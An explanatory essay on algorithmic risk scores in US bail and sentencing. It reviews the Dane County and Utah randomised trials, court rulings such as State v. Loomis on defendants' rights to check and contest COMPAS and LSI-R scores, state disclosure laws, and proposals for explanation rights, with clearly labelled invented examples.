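In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout of it only when the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

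The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. In every case the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account. The defence sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim. In the first report, the printout had little overall effect. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 cases with it.

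Equal totals can hide changes in who gets bail, as they did in Virginia. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the tool's recommendation. The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it, a rise that chance would not easily explain. In the paper's counts, the printout led the judge to set cash bail more often for people the tool recommended it for, and less often for everyone else.

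### Counting errors that nobody can see

Closer agreement with the tool improves decisions only if the judge makes fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind of mistake but not the second.

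Randomisation should give both groups about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond, so each extra one who gets a signature bond means one fewer unnecessary cash bail. In the first report's figures for new crimes, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the printout (52.4 percent) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) in the group with it. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower with the printout, although nobody knows how common it was to begin with. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime was also lower, at 21.3 percent compared with 22.4 percent.

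Together, that is 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. But by a rough calculation the margin of error is about seven points either way, and the same calculation for missed hearings and violent crime gives slightly more errors with the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for facts such as age and criminal record, found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. A trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of one or two errors per 100 cases, although they call their estimates relatively precise. The outcome data also changed between the two papers, with missed hearings recorded in 29 percent of cases in the first and 18 percent in the second.

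The first report also contains hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky. This evidence is weak because only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women. The printout had no substantial effect on racial differences.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool, but the records still allow a comparison between the judge and the tool. In the group without the printout, the two agreed in 659 cases, so replacing the judge would have changed nothing. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the researchers know from the records what those people did next. In the remaining 89, the judge set cash bail against the tool's advice. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated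 the range of possible results.

Across that range, the tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, particularly for non-white arrestees. The researchers also varied the weight given to an unnecessary cash bail relative to a wrongly granted signature bond, from a hundredth as much to a hundred times as much. The evidence did not favour the tool at any of these weights. For violent crime, it favoured the judge once an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent offence.

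This result reflects Dane County's recommendations more than the PSA's predictions. The county's rules, which turned the scores into advice, recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 percent. More lenient rules would have produced fewer false alarms from the same scores. Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges in another city did worse than a tool, compared the two at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not, so the strictness of the county's rules makes the tool look worse.

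They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have set unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did.

### One judge and half the cases

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part in the Dane County trial. That judge's habits may not be typical, and more cases from the same judge would not show whether they are.

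Another concern is that each judge sees a score in only half of all cases. Because people like to be consistent, the judge might ignore the scores, or might apply lessons from them to cases without one. Either would make decisions in cases with and without scores look more alike, and hide an effect that the score would have if every file included it.

In their simplest model, a judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that provides the score in half of cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow the tool in every case once the county adopted it fully. A trial can also overstate the effect, because a judge who can act on only so many high-risk warnings may heed them during the trial but tire of them when there are twice as many.

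These are models of what might happen. The Dane County judge gave the printouts some weight, since agreement with the tool rose. Checks described in the first report found no sign that one case's printout affected the next decision, but they can't show how the judge would have behaved with a score in every file.

### Decisions on paper in Utah

The second trial took place in four Utah counties (Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber), and Imai and colleagues published results from it in 2026. The researchers randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested more than once stayed in the same group. The dataset has 9,855 cases, apparently counting only each person's first arrest during the study. It leaves out people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read.

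Judges there decide from a file, without a hearing, so they have less information besides the score than judges in Dane County, and the score might be expected to influence them more.

When judges did not see the score, 52.7 percent of all defendants got cash bail even though the tool recommended releasing them without it. When judges saw the score, 46.1 percent did. The tool recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants, so judges' decisions went against that recommendation in about 80 percent of those cases when they did not see the score and 72 percent when they did. The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

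| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases in which the tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Cash bail, all defendants | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail, when the tool did not | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
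| Decisions that agreed with the tool | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool's recommendations were similar in both places, but the judges' decisions were very different. The recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both trials, seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had modest effects on judges at most. Still, Utah judges who saw the score released about five more people per 100 without cash bail, a difference too large to be chance with nearly 5,000 people in each group.

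The releases did not clearly increase new crime. Based on the combined published rates, about 16 percent of defendants in cases without the score had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with about 17 percent in cases with it. Chance could explain the difference, though a small real increase is also possible.

The tool's advice also contained information that judges were not using. Among people released by judges who had not seen the score, 9.8 percent of those the tool would also have recommended releasing had a new arrest or citation, compared with 17.4 percent of those it would not have.

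### What a risk score doesn't predict

The Utah paper does not give a single figure for whether the score improved decisions, because its main argument is that the answer depends on how cash bail affects people and how much each outcome matters. A risk score predicts only what happens without cash bail.

The researchers divide defendants into four types. "Safe" people will not be rearrested whatever the judge does, and "hopeless" ones will be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a new arrest in "preventable" cases and causes one in "backlash" cases. The first Dane County report assumed there were no backlash cases, though it acknowledged that the financial strain of raising bail could push someone into crime.

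In an invented example, everyone in two groups of 100 people has a 30 percent risk of rearrest if released, so a risk tool gives them all the same score. Cash bail would prevent all 30 arrests in the first group, but in the second it would prevent none and cause five more. Suppose that setting bail for one person does a quarter as much harm as one new arrest, and count each arrest as one unit of harm. In the first group, release causes 30 units of harm and bail causes 25, so bail is slightly better. In the second, release also causes 30 units, but bail causes 60, with 25 from the bail itself and 35 from arrests.

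The researchers propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each type. A court could combine it with its own view of the harms, including an extra penalty, which they call regret, for setting bail when the defendant would have stayed out of trouble anyway. When they weighed the Utah decisions this way, those made with the PSA looked better the more harm they attributed to cash bail, because judges set it more often without the PSA. Under other assumptions the result is less clear.

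The argument is sound, but a triage score would be harder to build than a risk score, and the paper does not build one. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so the estimates rely on the researchers knowing everything that influenced the judge's choice. That is plausible in Utah, where they had the same files as the judges, but much less so in a live hearing like Dane County's. Someone would also have to decide how many unnecessary bails are as bad as one new crime.

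### A trial of context

The Utah judges saw the three scores, the nine facts used to calculate them, the events in the person's record behind those facts, and a recommendation. The Dane County printout was similar. Both trials therefore compared giving judges partly explained scores and a recommendation with giving them neither. The extra agreement could have come from the numbers, the explanation or the recommendation. Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation can change decisions even when judges already have the prediction.

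Testing the effect of context would take at least three kinds of file: one with no score, one with a bare score, and one with the same score explained. For Daniel, the invented defendant arrested outside a bar, the bare version would show "new arrest: 5" and "violence flag: yes". The explained version would add the local rearrest rate for each and show that his pending shoplifting charge and his age accounted for most of the points. Researchers could isolate the effect of recommendations by leaving them out of every file, or by adding them at random to half the files of each kind.

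Researchers should not give the same judge a random mixture of bare and explained scores, because a judge who has learned what a 5 means will remember it when the next file shows only the number. They could adapt the two-level design that Raji and Liu recommend, first assigning judges at random to receive either bare or explained scores, then choosing at random which of each judge's cases include a score. Suppose showing the score raises agreement with the tool from 70 to 73 percent among judges given bare scores, and from 70 to 78 percent among those given explained ones. Context would then have added five percentage points to the score's effect.

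Such a trial would have to be large. If context added only three points, a simple comparison could need as many as 4,400 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same judge resemble each other. It would also need dozens of judges, and it should run for well over two months, because the effect of Travis County's tool had disappeared by two months.

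The trial should measure changes in errors, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, rather than how often judges agree with the score. Judges who understand a score better may follow it less often and make better decisions.

At sentencing, researchers could vary the pre-sentence report, giving some judges only a risk category and others the reoffending rate and the three most influential factors, as Stevenson and Slobogin propose. The trial could show whether judges give shorter sentences to young offenders when the report names age as the main reason for a high score. Researchers could measure this from the sentences, without waiting three years for reconvictions. Counting errors would not work at sentencing, because sentences also depend on blame.

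## What defendants can find out and contest now

If a judge punishes someone partly because of a risk score, that person should be able to check the score, and US courts accept this in principle. How much a defendant can check in practice depends on the state, the tool, and whether the defence attorney objected in time. Nobody has yet run an experiment that could show whether explaining scores leads to better sentences, but a defendant's claim to an explanation doesn't depend on that.

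### Due process without the rules of evidence

The claim rests on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty. At sentencing, due process gives defendants a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), and a fair chance to dispute what the judge has read. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Court threw out a death sentence that a judge had imposed partly because of information in a pre-sentence report that the lawyers never saw.

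At trial, the rules of evidence would also protect the defendant. Lawyers who want to put a scientific forecast before a jury must first convince the judge that the method is reliable, under a test that federal courts and many states take from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). But in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), a case about the LSI-R questionnaire, the Indiana Supreme Court explained that the state's evidence rules don't apply at sentencing, except those on privileged communications. This lets the judge consider the widest range of relevant information. Due process still forbids a sentence based on unreliable information, but the defendant must prove that it is unreliable.

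A risk score can reach a sentencing judge in the pre-sentence report before anyone has shown the court that it works. The defence then has to explain what is wrong with it, often within days.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known challenge to a risk score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

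The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS bar chart that rated Loomis as high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning from the state's corrections department that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as a reason for the sentence anyway. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the results of the risk tools. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

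When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, his expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Judge Horne did not know whom COMPAS was comparing Loomis with, or whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he would have imposed the same sentence if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. The case then went to the state's highest court, where Loomis made three arguments.

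### Checking the answers but not the sum

Loomis first objected that Northpointe treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. He compared himself to the defendant in *Gardner* because he couldn't verify his score without knowing how COMPAS had produced it.

The justices thought the comparison was imperfect. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, and it listed 21 questions about his record with the answers. According to those answers, he had 12 earlier arrests and had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole. He could check the answers against public records and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

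A defendant who can see the list of answers used to calculate his score can contest errors in it. If the list gave him 12 arrests when he had two, his attorney could prove the mistake. But seeing the list doesn't help a defendant whose answers are all correct and whose score is high because the tool gives too much weight to one of them.

Wisconsin's corrections department explained that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision, will score medium or high on the violence scale without ever having committed a violent offence. A defendant like that needs to know the weights to see how much of the score comes from age, because a list of correct answers doesn't show this.

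Loomis also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while Wisconsin law entitles each defendant to an individual sentence. The justices agreed that a sentence based mainly on a score would raise a due process problem, but they thought a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more complete information. They noted that the corrections department predicts its staff will disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and they expected judges to use the same freedom to disagree. This makes the judge's override the main safeguard. It may be a weak one, since in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, nine in ten bail judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

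Loomis's third argument was about gender, and the secrecy of the formula made it hard to discuss. He thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women. The justices decided they didn't need to know who was right, reasoning that a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both men and women.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical records, and 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women reoffend. A tool that ignores gender will give all of them the overall rate of 37 percent, which overstates the women's risk by 12 percentage points and understates the men's by 3.

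Loomis argued that a generalisation can be unconstitutional even if it is accurate. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The US Supreme Court struck down the law despite the state's supporting statistics. But that case concerned equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination, and Loomis had brought only a due process claim. The Wisconsin justices found no proof that Horne had relied on gender, and they did not decide the equal protection question.

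### What the court allowed

All seven justices upheld the sentence, and two wrote separate opinions. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what the conditions of supervision should be. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score can't be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also give reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

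These rules are hard to apply together. Suppose two people face prison for the same offence, and the judge diverts the one with the low score and imprisons the one with the high score. The judge has used the scores only to decide on diversion, as the ruling permits, but has thereby also used them to decide who goes to prison, which the ruling forbids.

The limits on how judges may use risk scores are also hard to enforce. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted Judge Horne's later statement that COMPAS had made no difference to Loomis's sentence, although he had named the risk tools in court as a reason to refuse probation. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record. But judges can't easily tell how much a score swayed them, and a defendant who thinks a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. That is harder when the defendant has a serious record,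 because the judge can list plenty of other reasons for the sentence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is clear in theory, but an appeal court cannot apply it because it cannot know what a judge was thinking.

### Five warnings

The justices also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, in addition to the limits on its use. The warnings tell the judge that:

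- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing the weights and the method of scoring;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and can't pick out a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
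- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions such as treatment and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The justices hoped the warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and they wanted the list updated as new research came in. An unsigned comment on *State v. Loomis* in the *Harvard Law Review* argues that the warnings can't help judges do this because they don't name the studies on race or indicate how serious the findings were. A judge who distrusts the score still doesn't know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The comment adds that judges lack the technical knowledge to work this out themselves, that official endorsements encourage them to use the tools, and that seeing a number first may anchor their thinking even if they distrust it. It recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

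The first criticism is the strongest, because none of the five warnings contains a number. The justices had read ProPublica's findings and could have given judges its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. They could also have required the reoffending rate for each score. The claim about anchoring is less certain, because experiments with risk scores have given mixed results. But in the experiment with former jurors, warnings modelled on Wisconsin's did not change participants' bail decisions, which supports the general pessimism about warnings.

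In her separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson proposed instead requiring the sentencing judge to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. An appeal court could review that explanation, and judges would have to learn something about the tool to give one. She also thought her colleagues were wrong to reject a brief from Northpointe, since neither side's lawyers could answer most of the court's questions about COMPAS.

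### Indiana and Kansas on the same questionnaire

Six years before *Loomis*, Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in the high category, and the judge mentioned the score twice while sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had ample other reasons, including Malenchik's criminal history and earlier failures on probation.

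The justices were much more enthusiastic about risk assessment tools than Wisconsin's justices would later be. They encouraged judges to use the tools when choosing treatment or designing probation, but said that a score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and should not determine the length of a sentence. The LSI-R's own manual supports that limit, stating that the tool was never designed to help set a just penalty.

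On the same day, the Indiana Supreme Court applied this rule in *J.S. v. State* (2010), where a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a reason for leniency. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the justices found no error in the judge's decision to disregard the score. An attorney in Indiana can still cite a low score when asking for probation or treatment, but the judge doesn't have to be more lenient because of it.

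Malenchik had also complained that the defence didn't get the scoring sheets before the hearing. The sheets matter because many of the questionnaire's items call for the probation officer's opinion, such as whether the offender has "some room for improvement" in an area of life. The justices were satisfied that Malenchik had received the pre-sentence report with the results, and could present evidence against them or challenge how the officer had carried out the assessment. It is difficult to see how an attorney could challenge the officer's assessment without the officer's answers.

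In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), three judges of the Kansas Court of Appeals took the opposite view of the same questionnaire, the LSI-R. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which someone with his record would normally get probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk, which allowed the sentencing judge to place him under community corrections, a programme Kansas reserves for people with at least a moderate score. The rating puzzled Walls, who had no history of violence or addiction and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record. His attorney asked for the completed questionnaire but got only the cover page, which gave totals under general headings.

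The trial judge refused to release the rest. State law gave the defence access to "diagnostic reports", but he reasoned that only a medical professional can diagnose. The appeal judges rejected this reading and also held that the refusal had violated due process. They ordered a new sentencing at which Walls would see the questions, the answers and the points for each one.

With that information, an attorney can find an item that looks wrong and see how many points it added. The order did not cover the publisher's proprietary material, which Walls had not requested, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a company claims the points themselves are secret. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, and it concerned the terms of probation.

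The two rulings conflict on whether the defence should see the scoring sheets. A lawyer could reconcile them by arguing that Kansas law made Walls's placement depend on the score, while Malenchik's judge could have ignored it. But a score can influence a sentence even when no statute requires it to, so the defence needs to check the answers in both cases.

### Iowa's unanswered question

In the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the defendant had even less information than Walls. Guise had pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his former girlfriend's door. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence with probation. The pre-sentence report contained one sentence about risk, which stated that a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised indicated supervision "at an intensive level". Although this recommendation concerned how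 closely to supervise Guise, the judge cited it in rejecting the agreement and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

Guise argued on appeal that this violated due process. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the question because his attorney had not objected at the sentencing hearing. It explained its reasoning in *State v. Gordon* (2018), decided the same day. Gordon had been convicted of sexual abuse, and one tool had rated him an average risk while another rated him a high risk. The court could not judge whether the tools were fair because nobody had presented evidence about how they worked. Both men could still claim in a separate case that their lawyers had failed them.

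The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) noted that the law professor Doug Berman had called the Iowa court's decision not to rule on the tool a dodge. That seems a little harsh, because the record contained one sentence about the tool and a ruling would have been guesswork. Indiana's justices had declared the LSI-R reliable after reading published research and briefs, while Wisconsin's had refused to endorse any study for or against COMPAS. The three courts disagreed about the tools and about what a judge needs to know before trusting one.

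| Case | Tool | What the defence saw before sentencing | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malenchik, Indiana, 2010 | LSI-R | Total, category and a breakdown, but no scoring sheets | Judge may consider the score |
| Loomis, Wisconsin, 2016 | COMPAS | Three scores and 21 answers, but no weights | Judge may consider the score, with limits and warnings |
| Walls, Kansas, 2017 | LSI-R | Cover page with totals | Due process violation, new sentencing |
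| Guise, Iowa, 2018 | Iowa Risk Revised | One sentence with a recommendation | No decision on due process |

Justice Brent Appel, who agreed with the result in *Guise*, explained why objecting is hard. The defence usually gets the pre-sentence report only a few days before the hearing. A serious challenge to a tool needs an expert, a defendant without money needs the court's permission to hire one, and the state will want its own expert. This can delay sentencing for weeks, so a client who is in jail and hopes for probation may have to stay there longer. Appel also suggested that Guise's attorney may have deliberately not objected, because the report mentioned the tool only in passing.

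Appel wanted courts to refuse risk scores presented without the statistics behind them, which he believed Iowa law required. He compared the scores to DNA evidence. Since 1998, Iowa courts have treated it as an error to tell a jury that DNA matches without giving the probability of a random match. He also pointed out that an Iowa judge may not consider arrests that never led to a conviction, and asked how a judge could properly use a tool that counted them. The record did not show whether the Iowa Risk Revised counts such arrests.

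In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider risk tools because they are "pertinent information" under the state's sentencing law. It left the due process question open because Headley had not objected. The Iowa Court of Appeals rejected another due process claim for the same reason in 2021. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), Sheets argued instead that the judge had failed to recognise his own discretion to consider the risk information in the report. The Court of Appeals upheld Sheets's convictions but ordered a new sentencing.

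### An error with an unknown effect

Glenn Rodríguez's case shows how secret weights can harm someone who has found a mistake. In 2016, the parole board denied him release from a prison in upstate New York because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The score is only one of the things a parole board considers, but defendants at sentencing have the same difficulty contesting a mistake when the weights are secret.

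Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) explains that New York's version of COMPAS measures prison misconduct in two ways. It uses the official disciplinary record and question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez had a clean record, so he could show that a "yes" to question 19 was mistaken, but he couldn't show how much it affected his score. Correcting the answer would have left him at high risk if the question carried little weight, but with a heavily weighted question he might have had a low score and gone home a year earlier.

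Wexler wrote in a *New York Times* article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that Glenn Rodríguez returned to the parole board the next year with the same faulty score. He won parole that time, but he had to argue for it despite the score because he couldn't prove what the correct score would have been.

Daniel, the invented defendant arrested outside a bar, would be in a much better position with the PSA. If the record of his missed hearing were a clerk's mistake, his attorney could use the published table to show the judge, in a few minutes and without an expert, that his total for missed court dates should be 2 points instead of 4 and his total for new arrests 6 instead of 7.

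Errors in the data behind a score are probably not rare. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, that COMPAS can use up to 137 questionnaire items, and someone may mistype, misread or leave blank any of them. They note that some people had no way to correct a wrong score after it had been used to make a decision. The court in *Loomis* was right that defendants can check the inputs, but checking helps much more when they can also find out how a correction changes the score.

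The imbalance also came up in a Massachusetts case, in which Jose Rodriguez, sentenced to life as a juvenile, challenged a parole denial based partly on a proprietary tool called the LS/CMI. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief supporting him, reported that Justice Dalila Wendlandt asked at the hearing whether the parole applicant was the only person who had to rely on outside studies to learn how the tool worked.

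### Laws on disclosure and testing

Idaho's legislature went further than any of these courts. According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), Idaho was the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools. The law took effect on July 1, 2019, and is still in the state code (Idaho Legislature, *Idaho Code § 19-1910*).

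Idaho's law opens everything a developer used to build or validate a pretrial tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, the parties to the case may review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users can't claim trade secrecy to block a request in court for the development and validation material. An Idaho defendant whose score was based on a mistaken answer, as Rodríguez's was, could therefore find out exactly how that answer had affected it.

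MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reported that the bill's first version had also required tools to be free of bias, which drew objections in committee. That requirement would have been hard to meet, because Chouldechova's equation means that any imperfect tool is biased under some definition when base rates differ between groups. Inspection at least lets people find out which definition that is.

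The main limit of Idaho's law is that it covers only tools for bail and release, so it doesn't help a defendant with a secret score in a pre-sentence report. The PSA's weights are already public, so the law helps defendants most in places that use a different tool.

California's Senate Bill 36, also from 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. Regular local studies could give judges and attorneys evidence that the Wisconsin warnings lack about how accurately a tool predicts outcomes for local defendants. This law, too, covers only the pretrial stage.

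Virginia's House Bill 1642, passed in 2025, does cover sentencing. It requires a human to make decisions about detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and leaves recommendations from AI-based tools open to any objections existing law allows. Defendants gain little, because judges in Virginia were already making these decisions and the law creates no new right to see how a tool works. It may not apply to the NVRA, a table of points that anyone can read, unless courts define artificial intelligence broadly.

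Louisiana has moved in the other direction, with a new law that gives much of the parole board's power to a risk tool called TIGER. ProPublica reported that the tool has cut off thousands of prisoners from early release. The score depends on facts a prisoner can't change and gives no credit for rehabilitation, so a prisoner who finds every input correct could have nothing left to contest.

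## Proposals for explanation and challenge rights

Idaho's disclosure law covers only bail and release. Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed rights that would also help defendants at sentencing, who often first see the score a few days before the hearing. The table presents the main proposals as steps a court could follow. The deadlines and most of the remedies are illustrative.

| Proposal | Who gives what to whom | When | If they don't |
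| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The tool's owner gives the defence the weights and validation data | On request, before the hearing | The judge disregards the score |
| Plain statement | The probation officer gives the defendant and the judge the facts scored, the reoffending rate at that score and the error rates | With the pre-sentence report, two weeks ahead | The score comes out of the report |
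| Correction | The officer checks a disputed fact and scores the defendant again | Before the hearing | The judge decides the disputed fact |
| Expert help | The court pays for a defence expert | When the defence gives a specific reason to doubt the tool | The hearing waits |
| Reasons | The judge explains why the score did or didn't affect the sentence | At sentencing | An appeal court orders a new sentencing |
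| Validation and audit | The state publishes local results and gives outside researchers the data | Every few years | Courts stop using the tool |

### A three-point mistake

Owen, an invented defendant aged 24, has pleaded guilty to stealing tools from a building site. His state scores him on the same five facts as Virginia's larceny tool, but the points are invented. A total of nine or less counts as low risk, as it did in an early version of Virginia's tool. According to an official evaluation that Garrett and Monahan quote, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points in that version, and with one more he was no longer recommended for an alternative to prison.

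The pre-sentence report gives Owen 12 points. The scoring sheet comes with the report, so his attorney can see that three of the points are for an adult felony conviction. Owen says that case ended in a plea to misdemeanour trespass and 30 days in jail. The court clerk confirms this and gives the attorney the judgment. The attorney sends it to the probation officer, who scores Owen again.

| Fact about Owen | Points in the first report | Points after correction |
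| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Adult felony conviction | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier jail term | 2 | 2 |
| On probation at the time of the theft | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |
| Category | Higher risk | Low risk |
| New felony conviction within three years, people in that category | 38% | 19% |

The last row uses Virginia's rates for property offenders. The correction halves the risk reported to the judge, and the attorney needs perhaps two hours and no expert to make it. If the report had given only "higher risk", the attorney might still have found the wrong conviction, but couldn't have shown that it alone had put Owen in the higher category.

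The judge can still send Owen to prison because of what he stole or because the county has no programme for him. The correction works only because the mistake is in a public record. If the felony conviction were real and Owen objected that four points is too many for being 24, he would need the data behind the scale, someone to analyse them, and a judge with time to listen.

Owen also had to find the mistake himself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), a paper on contesting algorithmic decisions under European law, puts that duty on the decision-maker, who must make sure the input data are accurate. In Owen's case, the officer would check the judgment before scoring him. That is fairer to defendants with overloaded attorneys, but it moves the work to probation departments, and those in Pennsylvania complained of overload before their tool was in use.

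### Trade secrets and a court order

*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Wexler, 2018) counted at least 21 states with a trade secret privilege in their rules of evidence. The privilege lets the owner of a secret withhold it from a case altogether. Developers of criminal justice software have claimed this privilege to refuse subpoenas, even when the court would have kept the material under seal.

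Wexler argues that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases. Courts already handle sensitive evidence such as medical records through protective orders, which limit who may see it and what they may do with it. She would give software owners the same protection "and nothing more". According to Wexler's (2025) list of publications, members of Congress included her proposal in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021. The bill did not become law.

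The legal scholar Natalie Ram thinks developers of these technologies would innovate enough without secrecy, according to the intellectual property blog Written Description (2017), which summarises her article. Vendors might answer that nobody will build tools without secrecy.

A federal court has ordered something close to Wexler's remedy in a civil suit about parole. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), eight people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the New York parole board in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had a high COMPAS score for felony violence, although he was 13 when he was convicted. The court required Northpointe to hand over the data on its comparison group and the regression models behind two of its scales. Only eight named lawyers could see this material, and they couldn't discuss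 it with their clients.

The prisoners' lawyers then wanted to show the material to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a public critic of COMPAS. Northpointe objected that this would threaten its "very existence". The court allowed the disclosure because Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had agreed to delete the files when the case ended.

The order is good evidence that a court can protect a vendor's property without denying the defence access to it. But the suit began in 2018 and the court did not order disclosure until February 2021, while a defendant like Owen has days or weeks. A state could avoid litigating disclosure case by case by making it a condition of buying the tool.

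Northpointe also argued that the models hardly mattered, because every named plaintiff except Delima had a favourable score when the board denied him parole. If that is right, seven of the eight men had nothing to gain from challenging the formula. Their problem was that the board disregarded good scores, and defence attorneys similarly complain that judges ignore low ones. Few judges gave secrecy as their main reason for distrusting a score, so disclosure would mostly help attorneys.

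### Point scales that anyone can read

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using secret formulas. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which she co-wrote, argues that the many definitions of fairness conflict, and that courts should first insist on transparency, which is easier to get. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) describes one of her models, CORELS, which groups new offenders with similar past ones. Anyone can inspect its data and use its code for free.

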